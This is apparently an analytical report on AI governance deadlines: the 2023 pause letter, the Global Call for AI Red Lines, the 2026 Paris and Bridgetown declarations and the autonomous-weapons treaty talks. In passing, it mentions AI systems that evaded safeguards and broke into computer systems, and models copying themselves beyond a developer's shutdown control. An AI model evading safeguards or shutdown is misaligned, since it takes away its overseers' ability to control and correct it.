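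The findings do not show what the Institute itself intended. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. All the other signatories first heard of it when the Institute asked them to sign.

### Whether the organisers expected a pause

When the six months ended, Tegmark told Albergotti, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his key goal had been to legitimise an anxiety that people were hiding for fear of looking like Luddites, so that they would feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He was therefore "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". An organiser whose demand has just failed has an obvious motive to say this, so his account is worth comparing with what the Institute published in the letter's first days.

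Some of that material supports him. In its newsletter of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute recalled the physicists who unsuccessfully petitioned in 1945 against using the atomic bomb on Japan. It then asked readers how likely AI laboratories were to pause, given the commercial and geopolitical pressures on them, and whether anyone could put the genie back into the bottle. This suggests that the institute was not confident of success. The request for a government moratorium also shows that the drafters had planned for a refusal. In the FAQs, the staff were already pleased that the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern", which is close to the purpose that Tegmark described six months later.

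Other passages fit his account less well. The FAQs describe a pause by the companies as the central hope. They say that the companies would probably like one but felt unable to stop while their competitors kept going, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. There would have been little point in arguing that a pause could happen if the letter's main purpose was to start a conversation.

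The organisers probably hoped for a pause, thought it unlikely, and expected the request to be useful even if the companies refused. Tegmark's later claim about his expectations is therefore believable. His claim about his *key goal* has less support, because in March the Institute presented the pause as the aim and public debate as a welcome effect. Readers in March could not have known that the Institute's president did not expect the immediate pause he was calling for. Some will think this misleading, although campaigners routinely ask for more than they expect to get.

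### The expiry

The Future of Life Institute published a statement on 21 September 2023, a day before the six months ended. In it, Aguirre accused AI companies of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems while they were unable or unwilling to say when or how they might slow down. The Institute recommended that governments register large concentrations of computing power, audit AI systems for risks and biases, and license their deployment only after developers had proved them safe. It also published a list of questions for the companies to answer, but did not ask for another six-month pause. In *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, in its next newsletter, the Institute wrote more directly that "a pause never materialized".

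Eight prominent signatories added comments, and most were encouraged by the public response. Russell compared humanity before the letter to someone who answers an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office message, and said governments had now come back to the office and read the email. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people would react. This agrees with Tegmark's account, but both are weaker evidence because they were given afterwards.

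Marcus was the least satisfied. He complained that politicians had talked and posed for photographs but done too little. He wrote that legislators had passed no new laws and that no major company had committed to revealing what data it trained its models on. He was right about the laws in the United States and Europe. Members of Congress had drafted bills, including one from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to create a licensing system, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. But China's rules on generative AI services had taken effect on 15 August. Aguirre cited China's approval process for chatbots to Axios as proof that governments can slow the release of AI. The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public, so they would not have stopped a company from training a larger model for its own use.

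Marcus also wrote in his newsletter that he mildly regretted signing the letter because people had politicised and misread it, though he did not object to anything in it. Some had accused him of hyping AI, and others thought he wanted to ban all AI research. He did not expect a moratorium soon, because too many people stood to make money from AI.

The organisers adjusted their aims. Tegmark now made a conditional demand for a pause on more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards. Aguirre told Axios that the British government's AI safety summit, planned for November, was the best hope for "slowing down" AI, and Axios called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. He also hoped for American legislation in 2024, but Congress passed no general AI law that year.

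Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had cost its authors credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. He had a commercial interest, and one executive's opinion is weak evidence about a whole profession. He accused the letter's authors of virtue signalling by claiming that only they cared about humanity, a complaint unrelated to the missed date.

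### The letter's share in the policy events of 2023

The Institute claimed more for its letter as time went on. In March its staff wrote that the letter had "added to momentum for action that goes far beyond FLI's efforts". By September they credited it with starting the global conversation about AI risk. Their list of what had followed included the hearings and White House meetings already mentioned, a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, and polls showing public concern.

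Politicians may have been reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than to the letter. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Hurst (2023) recalled in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that the letter arrived amid a flurry of public interest in such tools. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, only fifteen days before the first reports of the letter. These events are too close together to separate their effects by timing, so the test has to be what officials said when they acted.

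Tegmark cited the Senate hearings as an example of the letter's success. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the 16 May hearing with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks written by ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT was the main reason for the hearing, and the senators would probably have summoned Altman, whose company made it, even without the letter. But it is hard to see why anyone would have asked him about a moratorium without the letter. Signatories also had a chance to make their case to the Senate, Marcus at that hearing and Bengio and Russell in July, although all three were eminent enough to be invited without having signed.

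There is direct evidence of the letter's influence in Europe, although the dispute there over regulating general-purpose AI had begun earlier. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by March 2023 technology companies were lobbying to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 out of it. The Future of Life Institute told its subscribers about this lobbying two days after the letter became public. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the act published a response to the letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they called for an international summit. In June the Parliament adopted a draft with duties for the developers of general-purpose systems. The letter probably helped those who already wanted these duties.

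Another example seems weaker. The Institute's September newsletter mentioned that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had referred to the risk of extinction from AI in her annual address. She was quoting a different document, a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published in May with the signatures of Altman and other heads of AI companies. They had declined to sign the letter demanding that they stop work, but signed this warning, which made no specific demands of them. The pause letter may have made the warning easier to sign, as Tegmark's account suggests, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

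The letter's influence is hardest to judge in the case of the British summit. On 29 March, the day the press reported the letter, the British government published a policy paper that proposed light regulation and no new regulator. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on the dangers of the most advanced systems. ChatGPT had already been public for four months when the policy paper came out, so it does not explain the change by itself. Other possible explanations are GPT-4, the letter, the May statement on extinction, and Sunak's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The government also chose Ian Hogarth, an investor whom Marcus lists among the letter's signatories, to lead its new AI taskforce. Signing the letter did not disqualify him, but his appointment does not prove that the letter mattered, because he had also published a widely read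 essay on the same theme in April.

The evidence supports a smaller claim than the Institute's. Hearings and new rules would very likely have come without the letter, because politicians had ChatGPT on their own phones. The letter seems to have added the idea of deliberately slowing down, which senators and members of the European Parliament then felt obliged to discuss. Tegmark said he had wanted roughly this effect. The Institute also gained readers, with its newsletter growing from more than 25,000 subscribers at the end of March to more than 40,000 in September.

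No government imposed a pause. The closest any came to the letter's threshold was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above a set amount of computation but let them continue training. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but did not ask any laboratory to pause.

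## The end-of-2026 target for international red lines

The pause letter's organisers appealed to companies first and to governments only as a fallback. Exactly two and a half years later, on 22 September 2025, several of the same people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which is addressed only to governments. Its deadline is 27 days away, and governments will almost certainly not do what it asks by then. The call's organisers also named a much easier target, the start of treaty negotiations, which a group of governments could still reach in December. The statements leaders issued this autumn in New York, Paris and Barbados fall short of that target too.

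### The call and its signatories

The text is a few paragraphs long. The signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. They want "clear and verifiable" red lines that build on existing international frameworks and company promises, and hold every developer of advanced AI to the same thresholds. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society led the organising, with help from Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

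By the end of July 2026, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had the support of more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. The individuals included 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark signed both the call and the earlier pause letter. The call's list of signatories is about a hundredth as long as the pause letter's because the organisers invite only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". They also check each signature before publishing it, which avoids the kind of false names that appeared on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter.

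Some signatories work for the companies that an agreement would restrict. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Several prominent Chinese researchers and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed. The signatories come from a broader range of backgrounds than those of the pause letter, but the former presidents and ministers among them could no longer commit their countries to an agreement.

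### Why the call names no red lines

The organisers want scientists and diplomats to define the red lines together. They offer ten examples of possible red lines but do not endorse any specific one. Six concern uses of AI, such as giving a system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, generating child sexual abuse material, and manipulating whole populations with persuasive abilities beyond those of human experts. The other four concern what AI systems can do. One of these, the "termination principle", would forbid developing a system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

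An open list makes it easier to form a coalition. Someone who fears surveillance and someone who fears self-replicating software can both sign without accepting each other's priorities. The pause letter was more specific, and one of its signatories disagreed with almost every line. Governments may also be more willing to defend limits they wrote themselves.

The red-lines call left governments to choose the prohibitions, so a minister can welcome red lines in general and then object to each one in turn. Enforcement also depends on definitions, and some of the examples would be hard to define. One would cover AI systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". An inspector would have to know whose patches count, how quickly a good defender installs them, and how many flaws a system must exploit before the pattern is systematic.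 The landmine negotiators were banning a physical object and had an Austrian draft to work from. Governments that took up the call would have had to choose the prohibitions, define them, negotiate them and set up enforcement within 15 months.

The organisers have tried to narrow the list. In the six months after the launch, they held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. They report that the same six areas came up independently each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and the safety of children. This agreement is encouraging but may not be fully independent, since people who attend a workshop on red lines have probably read the organisers' examples. The six areas don't include mass surveillance, even though all 193 UNESCO member states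 accepted a recommendation against it in 2021.

### Two standards of success

The organisers set one standard in the call and another in the FAQs published with it.

| | The call | The FAQs' steps for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments should have done | Reached an international agreement on red lines | Initiated a UN General Assembly resolution, or issued a joint ministerial statement |
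| Content | Clear and verifiable prohibitions | The resolution would welcome red lines and invite negotiations; the statement would launch negotiations on a binding treaty |
| Enforcement | Robust mechanisms, already working | None until a treaty exists |
| Governments needed | Not specified | A majority of those voting to adopt a resolution; any group of willing states for a statement |

A government could meet the second standard by agreeing to start talks and still be years from meeting the first, because none of the treaty's rules or institutions would exist yet. The FAQs describe a later treaty with a list of prohibitions, means of checking compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international inspectorate, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, could check companies in every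 country.

The second standard is even weaker if read literally. The organisers wrote that a resolution "could be initiated" by the end of the year, and a single country can initiate one by submitting a draft. They probably meant an adopted resolution, since a draft the Assembly had not voted on could hardly invite anyone to negotiate. Even an adopted resolution would only be a recommendation.

The call's wording is the right test of whether governments met the demand, because it is the text people signed and the organisers warn that the FAQs may not reflect every signatory's views. The steps in the FAQs are more useful for judging partial progress. Laws and treaties that already existed in September 2025 should not count towards either standard. By then, the European Union had banned some uses of AI, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights had been open for signature for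 a year.

### The India summit in February 2026

The organisers hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi. Governments could have turned the separate promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 into common thresholds, and then written those thresholds into national regulation and public procurement rules.

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February. Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* (2026) indicates wide support for the resulting declaration. Its language was general. The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* quotes a sentence describing secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits". Analysts had expected little more, because the summit covered so many subjects and earlier summits had produced only vague promises.

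The United States signed the declaration, though it had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. But Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Dawn reported. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is critical of the industry and campaigns for stricter rules, thought the American signature was a bad sign. She called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said its wide support showed that the industry approved of it. Her reasoning is sound, because a government that rejects global governance has no reason to refuse a text that contains none. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of support for prohibitions.

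### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The organisers' plan also included two new UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, could publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others in Geneva in July, could then define a set of red lines in an outcome document.

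The panel seemed likely to support the call because both its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, had signed it. They presented the panel's preliminary report in New York on 1 July, at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). According to a timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". This warning gives governments a reason to consider prohibitions but leaves them to choose which ones. In November, delegates discussed one of the panel's thematic papers, which was about a different problem, the value of testing AI systems in local languages.

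The Dialogue was a less promising place to define red lines. At its launch in September 2025, Guterres said its goals were to help build safe and trustworthy AI, make different countries' rules compatible, and encourage open innovation (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). The General Assembly had created it so that governments and others could discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The two-day meeting opened on 6 July, and the Miami Herald noted at the time that nobody intended it to produce a treaty.

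Guterres told the delegates that safety was his first priority, and that it spreads when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Two governments could adopt all of these methods and still disagree about what to forbid. The Dialogue did widen the discussion, and Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI. But many of them were only beginning to engage with the subject less than six months before the organisers' date. The panel's fuller report and the second Dialogue are not due until 2027.

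The organisers had kept the end-of-2026 date, and at the end of July their website still listed the July Dialogue among the coming opportunities, along with the General Assembly in September and France's presidency of the G7 group of large democracies, which lasts until 31 December. Their account of the first year is mostly about momentum and agreement among experts, and it is too generous in places. They write that political leaders, including US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis, have supported binding international guardrails since the launch. Francis died five months before the launch, and US support for binding guardrails is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios had said in New Delhi.

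### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the day before the red-lines call's first anniversary, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported 22 endorsers on the first day, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Unlike the former presidents on the red-lines list, these endorsers could commit their governments.

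They asked companies for transparent safety procedures, mandatory testing before release, and evaluations by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

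The last proposal comes closest to a red line, because someone would have to define in advance which capabilities are alarming. But crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting, where governments would still have to decide whether to forbid anything. The leaders did not define the thresholds or set a date for the institution, and "explore" commits nobody to creating it. The document therefore also misses the organisers' easier standard. Its signatories are senior enough, outranking the ministers the organisers had imagined, but it does not launch negotiations on a treaty.

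The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign on the first day. France and Britain seem to have had no fundamental objection, because seven weeks later both signed a document in Paris that cites the September call approvingly. American opposition is more fundamental. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025, two days after the launch of the red-lines campaign, that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The Council met on AI again on 23 September 2026, two days after Stubb and Støre launched their call. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“* recalled that in the same month President Donald Trump obtained a voluntary safety code from technology companies. This suggests that he preferred to deal with the industry at home.

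Support for the September call kept growing, and by 20 November 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, added that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The increase shows how much attention AI now receives, but a leader can raise concerns about AI without wanting to ban any use of it. A comparison with 2025 would also be a better measure of the campaign's effect, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2017.

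### The Paris declaration

The organisers had also suggested that a "coalition of the willing" could promote red lines through the G7. The closest result is the declaration that President Emmanuel Macron's guests signed in Paris on 9 November, during France's G7 presidency. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published the same text as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Macron has called it the Paris Call for AI Security.

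Nine governments signed on the day: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though the heads of both had refused to sign the pause letter. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's report on the Barbados summit.

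The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, and to publish the results that are not sensitive. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Both groups promised to share information about serious incidents, though on this point the signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

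One of the developers' promises resembles the termination principle on the red-lines list. The Paris signatories committed to mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, including during training and when only their own staff are using it. The termination principle would prohibit a system without a reliable off switch, whereas the signatories promise to install one and name no penalty for a company that fails to do so. Their promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not help once a model has copied itself elsewhere or other people have downloaded it.

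The declaration contains no prohibitions, no plan for treaty negotiations and no dates for its promises. It does address several of the areas raised in the organisers' workshops, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its signatories agree with the red-lines campaign about many of the dangers, but for now they want to measure and manage them.

In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a country's market. A large enough group of countries could require this without American or Chinese consent. This would turn the voluntary declaration into something close to a rule, but the rule would cover only procedures, and no government could apply it to systems that a company never sells.

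### The Bridgetown summit and the one-year request

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and UN officials also expected Chinese experts. The agenda left out military uses of AI, though Guterres repeated there that he wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a ban is one of the organisers' ten examples of red lines, and states had agreed two days before the summit to spend two more years discussing it.

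The hosts issued a closing declaration in Bridgetown, where no negotiated text had been planned. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the declaration as a political appeal with no firm funding. The hosts want a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists its parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply these on their own. Gill had said of the document beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

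Guterres appears to have made two different requests that day. In his address, he called on states "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Speaking to reporters at the close, he said, "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown for Member States to begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX. The conflicting news reports are probably both accurate. His pronouns suggest that the one-year date was his own request ("I call"), while the weaker wording was what he and Mottley could issue together ("we"). However, Berliner Zeitung reported that he announced the one-year appeal with Mottley at the end of the summit, which complicates this explanation.

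States will meet the stronger request only if they agree on a framework by November 2027 and put it under independent oversight. Guterres has said he will recommend the subject to his successor, who may prefer another date.

Even a completed framework would differ in principle from red lines, which have to be the same everywhere. Guterres said he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model and wanted national approaches that work well together, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The organisers of the red-lines call want a treaty because companies could otherwise move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

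The summit did address a practical obstacle to enforcing any red line. Gill said that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government with no such team and no one able to test a model could sign a prohibition but would have to rely on others to discover violations. Guterres has proposed a fund to build this capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing declaration names no donors.

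Mottley said that Barbados should be able to switch off an AI system it has bought, and that sellers should have to accept this as a condition of sale. Her government could do this alone, and it would apply the termination principle through contracts. A small island has little bargaining power over a large AI company, so the idea would work better if many buyers insisted on the same clause.

### The position on 4 December

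The campaign probably contributed little to these events. The Paris signatories list the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the September leaders' call among the earlier work they are building on, but not the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The leaders who signed in September cited AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real computer systems, as well as warnings from scientists and company heads. These incidents and warnings would have alarmed governments without any campaign. The organisers may still have influenced officials in private, since they had met diplomats from several of the countries involved, including Canada, Japan and Britain.

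To meet the call's standard, an agreement must already be in operation and enforced. Governments could in theory announce a political agreement before the end of the year, but they have not settled which red lines it would contain, and no inspectorate exists to enforce them. The fastest of the four treaties compared earlier took 29 months to enter into force, and work on this one would have to start and finish in 27 days. The date has not passed, but the demand will almost certainly not be met.

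The standard in the FAQs is easier to meet. The General Assembly often takes decisions late in the year, and it voted to convene negotiations on both the nuclear ban treaty and the high seas treaty in the last days before Christmas. No country has a veto there, so American opposition could not stop a resolution. But a committee had already approved the nuclear resolution in October, and a proposal on AI red lines first made in December would leave delegations little time to consult their governments.

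A joint ministerial statement would be quicker, because it needs no vote. The 32 states behind the September call are the obvious group to make one, and could do so by replacing "explore" with "negotiate". They have already had two opportunities. Norway and Finland signed in Paris in November and planned to send ministers to Bridgetown two weeks later. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said there that the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Neither meeting produced a commitment to treaty negotiations. The governments most interested in controlling advanced AI have spent the autumn on testing, standards and incident reports, so a decision to launch treaty talks before 31 December is possible but unlikely.

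A resolution or statement would meet the easier standard if it referred to prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI and invited or launched negotiations on a binding treaty. A text on risk management alone would continue the work begun in Paris and Bridgetown, and a promise of further dialogue would leave the red-lines campaign roughly where it was when the Geneva meeting opened in July.

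## The 2026 date for a treaty on autonomous weapons

A ban on autonomous weapons is one of the ten examples on the red-lines list, and governments started work on it long before most of the others. When Guterres set the 2026 date in 2023, they had been discussing these weapons for about a decade, in a body that had produced weapons treaties before. They will still end 2026 without a treaty or a decision to negotiate one. At the conference in November, most governments wanted negotiations, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference could not decide anything without Russia's agreement.

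### What Guterres asked states to conclude

In *A New Agenda for Peace*, published by the United Nations in July 2023, Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The ICRC (2026) stresses that the aim is to prevent the most unacceptable weapons, not to ban all autonomous weapons.

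Guterres seems to have chosen the word "conclude" deliberately. In the same part of the paper, he recommended that states "launch negotiations" on a treaty for outer space, without giving a date. Stop Killer Robots, which counted 90 states in favour of a treaty at the time, had asked him only to support immediate negotiations.

In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* of October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric asked world leaders to launch negotiations "and to conclude such negotiations by 2026". They wanted to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict, including any weapon controlled by machine learning. For other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on the targets, the amount of force, and where, when and for how long armies use them. They also wanted a person to be able to step in and switch these weapons off. Human Rights Watch (2023) called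 the timeframe "bold".

"By 2026" could mean before the year began, but UN officials have read it as by the end of the year. That gave governments almost three and a half years. Three of the four treaties compared earlier took less time than that to get from a call or a mandate to signature. The date was therefore achievable if governments started soon and negotiated in a forum where a few opponents could not stop them.

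### The convention and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which members attach protocols, each on one type of weapon. It has five so far, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. A group of government experts first studies the subject and reports to the members. The members may then adopt a negotiating mandate, negotiate a text and adopt it as a protocol, which binds only the states that join it.

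The experts and the members both decide by consensus, so a single government can stop the process at any stage before adoption. Human Rights Watch (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that had repeatedly used this power to block negotiations. The rule has a purpose, since a treaty accepted by the main military powers is more likely to restrain the armies that own the weapons. But it has also made new agreements harder to reach. The members last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, notes that states have negotiated other weapons treaties outside this forum, such as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

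Every five years the members hold a review conference, where they can take larger decisions. The December 2021 conference ended much as the next one would. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules, and that the delegates sent the subject back to the experts. In 2023 the members gave the experts a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The experts were to agree on what a text might contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

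The mandate for the talks ran until the review conference of November 2026. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, therefore called the end of that year a "critical juncture". Governments could sensibly open negotiations then, but they would have far too little time to finish by Guterres's date, because the conference was due to close on 20 November, 41 days before it. In August 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) had already told governments that they needed a new forum to meet the deadline. Anyone who followed the talks closely could have known two years in advance that the convention would probably miss it.

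### Votes in the General Assembly

The main alternative is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A draft on weapons goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly for confirmation, so it can receive two different vote totals in the same year. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, explains how support rose between the two votes in 2024 when states such as Botswana and Grenada voted in favor.

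The other totals come from Stop Killer Robots, including its *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*; the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025); and an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
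| 2023 | 164 for | 152 for | Stop Killer Robots; Podar |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for | Stop Killer Robots; Podar |
| 2025 | 156 for | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Stop Killer Robots; UN General Assembly |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | None reported by 4 December | The Straits Times |

The number of supporters has hardly changed, but they have voted for stronger texts. The 2023 resolution, the UN's first on the subject, led to a report in which Guterres repeated his 2026 date, as the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* describes. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York for all states. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

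A government risks little by voting for a non-binding resolution, so the 163 that did so would not necessarily all join a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which tracks what governments say, counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument by August 2026.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia halted it before noon by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. Without consensus, the delegates could not adopt an agenda. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Much of the week's bargaining then took place in private. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, because he had excluded several states that are not members of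 the convention.

Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Reports differ on their timetable. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report, they sought a treaty within one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals: a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority backed early in the week, and a one-year version, which had about a dozen supporters. The reports could both be right if the seven began with the shorter period and most governments preferred the longer one. The United States suggested spending five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this and pointed out that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months, about the time the landmine treaty took.

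Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he reports some of Russia's objections secondhand. He writes that by Thursday evening delegates had put all the important words in square brackets, the usual mark for disputed text. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" was an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

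That night the governments that wanted a treaty made one concession after another. They first accepted, in place of a protocol, an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that delegates would presume to be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Both were gone by half past three, and the conference ended shortly before five.

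The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The verb matters less than the campaigners' anger suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But a convention is binding by definition, while an "instrument" may be anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines. Russia therefore gained more from the open legal status and the loss of any reference to prohibitions than from the verb.

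The United States, like Russia, opposed binding rules. It had done so in 2021 too, when it said it preferred a non-binding text to clarify what existing law requires. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, looked for a compromise, which suggests the two governments differed more in conduct than in aims. Antena 3 also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, although the same article reports that European states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some governments may have preferred a non-binding agreement but been willing to accept a treaty. SIPRI had warned a year earlier that the public debate hides such differences by reducing the issue to a choice for or against negotiations.

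The last-minute agreement resembles those in the bargaining experiments described earlier, but here the deadline put pressure on only one side. The expert group's mandate was about to end, so supporters of a treaty risked being left with no process at all. Russia, which did not want a treaty, could accept that result. This probably explains why the majority made nearly all the concessions.

### Achievement or failure

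Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She admitted that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. But she argued that states at least had a mandate to develop an instrument within two years, and that the way to a binding one was "still open". She urged them to start on the Monday. Thöni was also pleased, because members had agreed to begin work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion.

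The wording gives them some support. From 2023 to 2026 the experts' task was to formulate *elements* of an instrument, and now it is to produce the instrument itself and recommend its legal form. That is a step forward from 2021, when the members agreed only to continue discussions.

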